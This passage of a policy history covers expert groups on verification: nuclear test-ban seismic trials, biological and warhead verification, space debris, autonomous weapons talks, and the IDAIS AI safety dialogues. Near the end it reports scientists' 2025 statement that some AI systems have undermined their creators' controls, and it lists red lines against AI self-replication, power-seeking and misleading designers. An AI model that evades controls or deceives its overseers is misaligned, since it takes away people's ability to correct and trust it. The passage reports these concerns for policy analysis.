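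Many of the causes were mundane. Some operators typed messages by hand onto punched tape and made formatting mistakes. The three centres each asked for missing messages separately, so stations sent the same data several times. About 30% of the messages received were duplicates, and one arrived 24 times. In Stockholm, more than half of the replacement messages came too late to use. The centres therefore worked from different data and published different lists of events. Local activity also overwhelmed some analysts. Scott Base in Antarctica recorded 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus during the trial.

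The group recommended more digital instruments, direct communication between the centres and at least six weeks of preparation instead of two. The problems behind these recommendations would not have been obvious from a design on paper. The closest parallel to such trials in AI is the joint testing exercises of the AI safety institutes.

The main change in 1991 was the exchange of waveforms. The Soviet Union had proposed this in August 1986, and the group agreed the next year to test it on a large scale. Communications worked much better than in 1984, with satellite and fibre-optic links between the centres, although the Moscow–Washington link did not open until a week into the trial.

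Getting four centres to agree was the harder problem. According to preliminary results that the Conference on Disarmament (1991) published that August, only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four centres, and 60% by at least three. About 20% of the signal reports arrived late, and more than half did not match any event. About half of the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up large numbers of quarry blasts.

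The convenors of the group's study teams also acknowledged that the group had not yet addressed how to identify the cause of a seismic event, although this was crucial to governments monitoring a ban. After 15 years, the experts could exchange evidence well but had no common method for deciding whether it indicated a bomb.

For the third trial they replaced the four centres with one. Political changes at the end of the Cold War had also removed what North and Stead call long-standing objections to sending continuous waveforms as they were recorded, and primary stations now did this. Computers in Arlington searched the recordings for signals, drew up a first list of events, and then requested data from the auxiliary stations most likely to help. Analysts corrected the list. At the settings in use by 2000, they rejected about half of the events the computers had proposed, and about 10% of the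 events in the final bulletin were ones the computers had missed.

The single centre removed the conflicts between bulletins, but its analysts could still make mistakes. In 1996 two teams analysed the same data independently, and their results differed mainly on the weakest events. By February 2000 the centre had listed 99,212 events. It produced a bulletin for every day of those five years except one week in May 1995, when its database failed.

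The stations were less reliable. The group thought the centre should receive 99% of the data from each primary station. By mid-1996 only France and Japan had exceeded that level for long periods, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996). Most losses came from power cuts, lightning and broken equipment. Many national data centres operated only during office hours, so a fault could go unrepaired for a long time. Continuous international links cost $100,000 a year on average.

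The trial also showed that arrays, in which many seismometers stand in a pattern and operate together, were worth their cost. The eight best-performing stations were all arrays. Adding up the recordings from *N* instruments strengthens a common signal *N* times but random noise only √*N* times, so 16 instruments give a signal-to-noise ratio four times that of a single one. By the American formula of 1959, this would let a station detect an explosion with a quarter of the yield that a single instrument could detect.

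Because a government might alter its data, the group recommended a digital signature that would reveal tampering. A field test indicated that the method worked.

The trials still left out much of what a government would want to know about verification. Because they recorded mainly natural earthquakes, they measured how reliably the system collected data and how weak an event it could detect, but not the probability of catching a country that was trying to hide a test. That probability matters most for deterring secret tests.

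### American instruments in Kazakhstan

While the group was preparing to exchange waveforms, some American scientists arranged to record their own inside the Soviet Union. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Soviet Union had suspended nuclear testing the previous August, but the United States had not. In July, American seismologists set up the first of three stations in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the main Soviet test site. The two organisations also arranged for stations near the American test site in Nevada.

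The seismologists measured background noise and how earthquake waves travelled through the region. In September 1987 they also recorded chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons, which released a tiny fraction of the energy of a nuclear test. The ground was quiet and carried high-frequency waves well. These results supported scientists who thought that stations inside the Soviet Union could detect explosions well below one kiloton.

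But the Soviet authorities did not let the Americans use the stations to monitor Soviet nuclear tests. After testing resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments whenever a test took place.

The project did not lead directly to a treaty. It mattered politically because the Soviet Union had admitted foreign scientists and their equipment to a region near a secret test site, after decades of treating such access as a cover for spying. The project also coincided with a wider change in Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev, who accepted inspections in several other arms talks in 1986 and 1987. It is hard to tell whether the scientists helped cause that change or just benefited from it.

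### Measuring the same explosions

The other bilateral effort was official and had a narrower purpose. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the superpowers had signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved it. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, but many seismologists thought this accusation was based on a mistake about geology.

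The rock deep under Nevada is relatively hot and absorbs more seismic energy than the rock under Kazakhstan. The same bomb therefore produces a stronger signal at distant stations when it is tested in Kazakhstan. Suppose the difference is 0.4 magnitude units and a tenfold increase in yield raises the magnitude by 0.75. An analyst who used the Nevada formula for a Soviet test would then overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.75), or about 3.4. A legal test of 150 kilotons would appear to be about 510 kilotons.

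The two governments addressed the dispute with the Joint Verification Experiment. They set off one nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another in Kazakhstan on 14 September, and scientists from both countries measured each at the site. The American government preferred to measure yield with an electrical cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and scientists calculate the yield from how fast it shortens. The Soviet side preferred seismic measurements. Seismic stations also recorded both explosions, so experts could compare the two methods and correct the seismic formula for each site.

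In June 1990 the governments signed a new verification protocol to the 1974 treaty. It let each side use the cable method, or seismic stations in the other's territory, for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 that September, and it came into force in December.

This is good evidence that a joint trial can help settle a dispute over a method. But it does not show that a trial can make governments want an agreement, because the superpowers had begun new talks on testing in November 1987, before they agreed on the experiment. The limit was also generous, since both countries could continue to test weapons ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

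### What the negotiators took from the experts

Talks on a complete ban opened at the Conference on Disarmament in January 1994. The group reported to the same conference, and under their mandate the negotiators were to take its work into account. According to *Norway's NDC* (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug 1996), one of the two main aims of the third trial was to give the negotiators timely technical information. In 1995 the Swedish ambassador, Lars Norberg, led the working group on verification. The Acronym Institute records that the working group appointed seven people to focus on particular parts of the system.

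Much of the group's seismic design went into the treaty:

- The group had proposed about 50 primary stations and 100 to 150 auxiliary ones. The treaty provides for 50 and 120.
- Participating countries send data to a single international data centre, as in the third trial.
- Primary stations send waveforms continuously, and the centre requests data from auxiliary stations when it needs them.

By August 1996, 32 of the treaty's 50 primary stations and 38 of its 120 auxiliary stations were taking part in the trial. The existing network had too many auxiliary stations in North America, Europe and Australia, so the negotiators replaced many of these with sites in regions that the trial had covered poorly.

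The treaty also has three networks that the seismologists did not design. One detects sound waves in the oceans, another detects very low-pitched sound in the air, and the third collects radioactive particles and gases. These networks followed the seismic model and use the same data centre. Altogether the treaty lists 321 monitoring stations.

The data centre publishes measurements and can filter out events that look natural, but it leaves the hardest judgement, whether an event was a nuclear test, to each government. This arrangement probably helped the experts reach consensus, since they never had to agree on whether a member's country had carried out a test.

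Diplomats also had to settle the rules for on-site inspections, which the experts of 1958 had left open. Under the 1996 treaty, an inspection goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approve it, and the suspected country has no veto.

### Did the experts bring about the treaty?

The group had worked for more than 17 years when negotiations opened, and political events explain the timing much better than its research does. The Soviet Union paused testing in October 1991 and dissolved two months later. France paused in April 1992. The US Congress then passed a law that halted American tests for nine months from October 1992, and President Clinton extended the pause in July 1993. In August the conference agreed to negotiate. A technical breakthrough is an unlikely cause, because four centres had produced conflicting lists in the group's latest large trial.

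Other political pressure helped set the deadline. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide its future in 1995, and many countries without nuclear weapons wanted a test ban in return for extending it. When the members extended the treaty indefinitely that May, they called for a complete test ban no later than 1996.

Politics also influenced the technical work. The group could not plan a large exchange of waveforms until the Soviet Union was willing, or plan for continuous data until the Cold War was ending. If the decisive states had wanted a ban in 1980, they would have had to accept a much cruder monitoring system or speed up the experts' work.

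The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, including some that the verification system might miss. The system's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, and smaller ones in many places. Governments knew about this gap when they agreed to the ban in 1996, whereas in 1963 they had left out the tests that were hardest to police. By 1996 the nuclear powers had less need to test, and an important part of the United States' decision was confidence that scientists could maintain existing weapons without explosions.

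The best evidence for the group's contribution comes from comparing the seismic network with the treaty's other three monitoring networks. No standing international group had spent two decades preparing those three, yet negotiators put them into the treaty in under three years, and they could probably have agreed on a seismic network in the same way. But in *Monitoring a CTBT*, Ringdal (1996) described seismic monitoring as the most developed of the four methods, and it stayed ahead for years. Most of the primary seismic stations were already working when the treaty opened for signature. The first of the treaty's stations for detecting low-pitched sound in the air began sending data only in December 1999, and in 2000 only two of its underwater listening stations were operating.

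The group therefore seems to have made the treaty's verification better and much quicker to start. It also left negotiators with fewer technical questions to settle before a tight deadline. The claim that there would have been no treaty without the group is much weaker. Twenty years of joint work probably also made the verification system easier to trust, although this is harder to document. Many of the experts later worked for the treaty's organisation or represented their governments there.

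Preparation on this scale needed a sponsor. The American defence department paid for the Arlington centre, the only international data centre in the last trial, so one of the decisive states both hosted and financed it. Visiting scientists from more than 30 countries helped to develop, run and evaluate the centre, and its software later went to the treaty's permanent centre in Vienna. These arrangements probably limited the risk that the United States would capture the group's work, as did the rule that the group could adopt nothing without consensus.

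### A working monitoring system without a treaty in force

India blocked consensus on the text in August 1996. It objected that the nuclear powers had not committed to disarm, and that the treaty could not come into force until India joined. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later.

The treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries that had nuclear reactors when it was drafted. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Verification was one of the objections. Senators also had to consider whether American weapons would remain reliable without tests, as Corden points out in a 2013 article for the American Physical Society, and a better seismic network could not settle that question.

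In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, saying it wanted to match the position of the United States. That left nine of the 44 countries without a ratification in force. Russia, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel were only signatories, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. At least seven of the nine, counting the Soviet Union as Russia, had sent experts to the seismologists' group. India attended the first session, and its station delivered 96% of its data in the 1984 trial. Working on verification for years evidently did not commit a government to the ban.

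*Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), attributes the delay to political and institutional obstacles. In June 2026, the CTBTO Youth Group (2026) still described the treaty's entry into force as a future event.

A preparatory commission in Vienna has run the monitoring system provisionally since 2000, even though the treaty is not in force. Console puts the flow of data at 36 gigabytes a day. The system detected all six of the nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep its stations running. But the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site, because the right to demand an inspection begins only when the treaty comes into force.

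## Expert groups that produced no treaty, 1991 to 2026

The seismologists at least saw governments adopt a treaty, but other experts' work on biological weapons, nuclear warheads, space debris and autonomous weapons over roughly the same decades has not led to a binding agreement. Much of that work was technically good, and each effort stopped at a different point.

### Biological weapons: 21 measures and a rejected protocol

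The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975 with no system for checking whether its members obeyed it. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. By then the members had asked government experts whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in Geneva in 1992 and 1993 under a Hungarian diplomat, Tibor Tóth.

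The 1990s looked like a good time to negotiate a treaty. VERTIC's *Thirty years of Trust & Verify* (2019) describes them as a decade of multilateral collaboration, in which governments completed treaties banning chemical weapons and nuclear tests.

VEREX identified 21 possible measures. Some, such as declarations, satellite images and monitoring scientific publications, needed no visit. Others took place on site, including interviews, audits of records, sampling, medical examinations of staff and continuous monitoring by instruments. The experts judged how well each measure could distinguish banned work from permitted work, what it would cost and how it might affect commercial secrets. They reported in September 1993 that no single measure was enough, but that some combinations could increase confidence.

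Separating banned from permitted work is very hard in biology. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. A weapons programme can start from a single vial and produce what it needs within days or weeks, so inspectors cannot keep accounts of the material as they can with plutonium. Staff can sterilise the equipment before an inspection. Anthrax also occurs naturally in soil, so a positive sample may not be evidence of a weapons programme.

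False alarms would therefore be common. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 laboratories and factories, two of which hide weapons work. If they catch a violator half the time and wrongly suspect an innocent site 2% of the time, they will raise about 21 alarms, only one of them genuine. Each wrongly suspected company might have to open its records or hand over samples of microbes that its competitors would like to have in order to prove its innocence.

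VEREX did not measure these rates and would have struggled to, because nobody had a set of known secret weapons laboratories to test inspections on. The seismologists had been able to practise on thousands of natural earthquakes. The Netherlands and Canada did hold a trial inspection at a vaccine factory, but that could only show how a visit would work and how much it would disturb the company.

The best real evidence came from Iraq, where UN inspectors had far greater powers than any treaty was likely to give them. They found that Iraq had imported dozens of tonnes of the nutrient medium used to grow bacteria, much more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, four years after the inspections began, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme. Auditing could evidently work, but it was slow even with those powers.

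Negotiations on a verification protocol began in January 1995, again under Tóth. In March 2001 he circulated a complete compromise text of about 200 pages. Countries would declare their most relevant facilities, an international body would visit some of them at random, and members could request investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected both the text and the approach behind it. He argued that it would not deter cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year.

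Mahley's technical objections were reasonable. American drug companies had also opposed routine visits, and their concern about trade secrets was probably sincere. But Washington's European allies knew about the same weaknesses and were still willing to work from the text. The United States had more to protect than most of them, including the largest biotechnology industry and secret research on defences against biological attack. It also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls, since Iran and several other developing countries wanted it to loosen them. The technical uncertainty made a refusal easy to defend, but it does not explain why some governments refused and others did not.

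The chemical weapons ban of 1993 suggests that governments can agree on a treaty even when it covers a dual-use industry. It provides for inspections of chemical plants, and the industry helped governments work out the rules through practice inspections. Chemical weapons are easier to police than biological ones, though, because a militarily useful stock weighs tonnes and cannot be grown from a small sample.

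In July 2025, VERTIC's bulletin reported that the Biological Weapons Convention had 189 members but still no verification system and no agreed measures for checking compliance. It also argued that the ban remains a strong norm, since no state will admit to an offensive programme.

### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

Experts have methods for verifying the dismantlement of nuclear warheads, but there is no negotiation that would use them. Inspectors need to know that a warhead is real without seeing its design, because the country will not show it to them and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states acquire such weapons.

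Britain and Norway began working on this problem in 2007. In a trial in Norway in June 2009, their experts practised dismantling a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The two countries swapped roles, so Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear power, and the British team played inspectors from a non-nuclear state. In a second exercise, in Britain in 2010, they practised admitting inspectors to a sensitive site.

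The two countries also built a prototype of an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures the radiation from an object, compares it with agreed criteria for weapons plutonium, and displays only a green or red light. The difficulty is that the inspectors worry the host has rigged the instrument to show green, while the host worries the inspectors have hidden a way to extract the full measurement.

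Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, three researchers in the United States, proposed a method in 2014 that never records the secret measurement. The host sends neutrons through a warhead towards a set of detectors. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so before the test the host secretly loads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same agreed total. The table uses invented numbers and a total of 1,000.

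| Detector | Secret preload | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 350 | 650 | 1,000 | 500 | 850 |
| 3 | 880 | 120 | 1,000 | 120 | 1,000 |

With a genuine warhead, inspectors see about 1,000 counts at every detector and learn nothing about its shape. The fake leaves a gap of 150 counts at the second detector, nearly five times the usual random variation of about 32 (√1,000). The host also varies the preload at random, so the total has the same scatter at every detector and inspectors learn nothing from the noise either.

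The host might cheat by loading a set of detectors to match the fake. The host therefore has to prepare two supposedly identical sets, and the inspectors decide at random which one to use on a reference warhead and which on the object under inspection. If one set matches the fake, the inspectors have a 50% chance of putting it behind the reference warhead and exposing the trick. After five rounds with fresh detectors, the chance of catching a cheating host is 1 − (½)⁵, or about 97%.

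Goldston, Glaser and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. In real use, inspectors would also need a reference warhead they could be sure was genuine, perhaps one they had picked from a deployed missile.

The United States launched the wider effort, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, in December 2014 with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. More than 25 countries have taken part. The partnership worked through the steps of dismantlement and concluded in 2017 that suitable technologies and procedures offered a way forward, although hard problems remained. Russia and China attended early meetings as observers but did not stay. Most of the joint work has therefore been among friendly countries, without the rivals whose trust a treaty would need.

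VERTIC wanted to fill this gap with a permanent group modelled on the test-ban seismologists' group. In April 2017 it consulted 33 researchers, diplomats and policy-makers from 11 countries at meetings in Vienna and Pretoria. They agreed that such a group should include experts from states with and without nuclear weapons, and could do joint research while political conditions were poor. They preferred a mandate from the UN General Assembly, which had voted 175 to 0 the previous December to have experts study disarmament verification. VERTIC acknowledged that the task would be much broader than seismology because it would cover many kinds of material, equipment and facilities, some highly sensitive. In July 2025 its bulletin still carried an article about asking governments for their views on the idea.

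The methods have gone unused because no treaty has required them. Under the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, the two sides counted missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, but neither had to prove that it had dismantled a warhead. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a system that measured a real plutonium weapon component behind an information barrier, but it was never used under any agreement.

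"Ready" also slightly overstates how finished the equipment is. Both sides would have to certify it for particular warheads at particular sites, and a nuclear power has little reason to reveal the information this requires until it wants an agreement. Some of the remaining technical work therefore probably cannot happen before negotiations begin. The seismologists could do much more of their work in advance because an underground test sends its signal around the world.

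### Space debris: a number that the UN left out

Work on space debris involved fewer secrets, and nearly all the major space agencies took part. The American, European, Russian and Japanese agencies founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee in 1993, and the Chinese and Indian agencies joined later. The committee adopted its guidelines by consensus in 2002.

Its best-known recommendation is that an operator should make sure a satellite leaves low orbit, the region up to 2,000 kilometres above the ground, within 25 years of finishing its work. At 400 kilometres, the thin upper atmosphere brings a dead satellite down within a year or so. At 800 kilometres this may take more than a century, so the operator has to save fuel to lower the orbit. The 25-year limit was a compromise between the cost of that fuel and the growth in collisions that computer models predicted.

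The UN's space committee adopted its own guidelines in 2007, based on the agencies' text. The guidelines recommend that operators limit how long dead satellites and rocket stages stay in low orbit, but leave out the 25-year figure. They also state that they are not legally binding.

Compliance was poor for a long time. The European Space Agency estimated that in most years of the 2010s, operators cleared only about 5% to 20% of the satellites that would not have come down in time by themselves. Rocket stages did better, and by the time of the agency's 2025 report, about 90% of those in low orbit met the 25-year limit.

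Even perfect compliance with the 25-year limit would not solve the problem now. If 100 satellites a year reach the end of their lives and each stays in orbit for the full 25 years, there will eventually be 2,500 dead satellites in orbit at any time. At 2,000 satellites a year, there will be 50,000. A five-year limit would reduce that to 10,000.

The guidelines also did little to restrain governments with military reasons to ignore them. China blew up one of its own satellites in January 2007, a few months before the UN committee adopted its text, and created more than 3,000 trackable fragments. Russia blew up one of its own in 2021. Both countries' space agencies belonged to the inter-agency committee that had recommended against deliberate break-ups.

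The voluntary guidelines probably delayed a binding debris treaty only slightly. Some governments, including the United States, argued that guidelines made new law unnecessary. But the UN space committee works by consensus and had not produced a new treaty since 1979, so a debris treaty was unlikely in 2007 even without the guidelines.

They may also have helped some countries to adopt binding national rules. France put debris requirements into law, and the US communications regulator made debris plans a condition of satellite licences. In 2022 the regulator cut the time a satellite may stay in low orbit after its mission ends from 25 years to five, and in 2023 it fined the television company Dish $150,000 for leaving a satellite in the wrong disposal orbit. This resembles the Basel route but is much weaker, because operators can look for a more lenient country and no regulator can fine a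 foreign government for destroying a satellite.

### Autonomous weapons: researchers and the first principles

AI researchers were directly involved in the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator's intervention. Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2016 the convention's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Government delegations run the group, and many of its participants are diplomats and lawyers rather than technical experts.

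Thousands of researchers signed an open letter in July 2015 calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, briefed delegates to the talks in Geneva. He also helped make a short film about swarms of small killer drones, and campaigners showed the film there in 2017. Other researchers explained why a system that recognises targets well in tests may fail when the weather, terrain or enemy's behaviour changes.

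If a system makes no errors in 3,000 independent trials, engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. But this holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create different ones.

Researchers drew different conclusions. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that autonomous weapons might eventually obey the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers. Evidence about how present systems fail cannot settle whether governments should ban future ones.

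In 2019 the convention's members endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to such weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles set no limit on any particular weapon. Countries that wanted a ban could accept them as a first step, and countries that opposed one could accept them because they largely restated existing obligations.

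### An agreed definition and a weaker text

In 2023 the members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes debates over how to define the weapons and over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

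The draft of summer 2026 contained rules with some technical content. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and requirements for testing in realistic and variable conditions and for predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation. The ICRC considered this enough to start negotiating a treaty, but objected that the draft did not ban weapons that target people. The draft had also dropped an earlier rule that would have confined autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus, by contrast, may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but not after it returns to its normal route.

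The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after the United States and Russia removed much of this content. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three sources close to the talks. In about 15 hours of closed meetings, the two delegations deleted the requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation, a duty to consider ethics, and a provision that humans verify AI-identified targets before a strike. Each had about ten lawyers present, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had.

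The definition that survived covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that this wording leaves important questions open. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for example, a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together, though the chair maintained that this meant the same thing. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another computer may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack. These roles can change from hour to hour, which makes it unclear where the weapon system ends.

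A definition also commits a government to very little until a rule depends on it. The United States and Russia could accept a broad definition once they had weakened the duties attached to it. Governments can protect their weapons by narrowing the definition instead. In 2018 China proposed limiting the term to systems that, among other things, humans could not switch off once started, which would exclude almost any weapon an army would want.

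The experts in Geneva also had no method of verification and ran no technical trial of one. An armed drone may be able to wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, and the difference can be a software setting that nobody can see from outside. Researchers have since begun to study how to verify AI agreements more generally. But a good monitoring method alone would probably not have changed the opposing states' position, because they objected to legal limits as such.

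### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide whether to begin treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that they should. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports the campaign's statement that only about a dozen countries opposed such a text.

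The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to a Reuters report cited by Kommersant (2026), wanted a five-year mandate for a non-binding agreement. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the interpretation is partisan, but other reports confirm the outcome.

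| When | Proposed task for the expert group |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
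| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorized the delegation to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. The members adopted the last version on 21 November. The group will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the 2015 letter, complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had again agreed only to talk. The mandate improves on the one from 2023 because the group must now work on an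 instrument and not only on its elements, but it does not resolve the main dispute.

### The consensus rule

Each of the convention's 128 members can block a decision, which makes agreement difficult even without determined opponents. If every member independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all 128 would accept it only about 28% of the time. Governments influence one another, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows why drafters remove whatever any delegation dislikes. The rule also lets a government stay in the talks at no risk and weaken the text.

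The same rule can be useful in technical work. It made the test-ban seismologists' results harder for any government to dismiss. The seismologists could usually resolve a disagreement by collecting more data, whereas diplomats have no such way to settle whether an army may use a weapon.

Even without a veto, the decisive states could still refuse to join a treaty. The other members of the biological weapons talks could have tried to complete the 2001 protocol without the United States, but did not think it worthwhile. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions left the Geneva consensus process and completed treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. The treaties still led many other countries to destroy their stocks, although several of Russia's neighbours have recently left the mine ban because they fear an attack.

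Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the same route. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, so a treaty text could probably win a large majority there. The treaty would bind only countries that joined, and the United States and Russia would almost certainly stay out.

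## Unofficial dialogues and shared assessments among AI scientists, 2017 to 2026

AI researchers had written their own principles before the Geneva delegates endorsed theirs in 2019. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought more than 100 researchers, company leaders and others to Asilomar, California, where they adopted 23 principles that each had the support of at least 90% of participants. One was that AI systems able to improve themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures. California's legislature endorsed the list in 2018, but the list contained no thresholds or tests, and most participants came from North America and Europe.

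### Five meetings between Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023. As at Pugwash, the participants speak only for themselves. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

AI scientists from China and the West met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and released a statement the day before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, four of them at Chinese institutions. They recommended compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold, monitoring of large data centres and independent audits. They also wanted developers to shut down any system that crossed a red line, but had not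 yet defined those lines.

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, supplied them. By then 13 of the 24 signatories were based in China, among them the head of the AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
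- take actions that unduly increase its power;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Most of these lines are too vague for a regulator to apply. Someone would have to decide how much help with a weapon is "substantial", and which test measures it. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers. They also proposed that countries lose access to global markets unless an international audit found their rules adequate. Similar pressure spread the Basel capital rules.

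In September 2024, the scientists met in Venice and discussed how to verify compliance with the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds below those lines. A developer whose model crossed one would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the system is safe, for independent audit. The signatories also asked governments and philanthropists to fund verification research so that states could eventually check one another's claims.

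The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with deception. The first statement had treated loss of control as a future danger, but the signatories now wrote that some existing systems had shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls. According to IDAIS, they called for red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to coordinate the verification.

The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, had a narrower subject. Zhang's institute published the full statement (Tsinghua AIR, 2026). The scientists warned that terrorists, criminals and lone individuals would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They asked for a "legal compact rather than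 voluntary commitments alone", and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

The choice of subject probably made an agreement easier to imagine. The United States and China would both suffer if a criminal group could shut down a power grid, so this threat looks more like the coordination problem than the race. But a delay would not burden the two countries equally, because it matters most for models with publicly downloadable weights, which nobody can recall, and Chinese companies release many of the strongest ones.

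### Traces in official texts

Several Chinese texts share ideas with the statements. In September 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*. The framework lists AI systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power among future risks. This overlaps closely with the first two Beijing red lines, but the framework describes risks and does not ban anything. The ideas were also widely known by then. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a later TC260 text that mentions "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that speeds up its own development.

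The clearest link is with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose researchers signed the Venice statement. In July 2025 the laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines and earlier warning signs for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against it, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on that year's World AI Conference. This work measured some of the risks on the scientists' list but put no obligation on any company.

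The same conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. It proposed shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise and a system for sharing information about threats. Concordia AI notes that the conference, rather than the central government, issued the plan, and that nobody has publicly named the agencies that would carry it out. That November, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposed a system centred on the United Nations. The report's two leaders, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, had both signed IDAIS statements.

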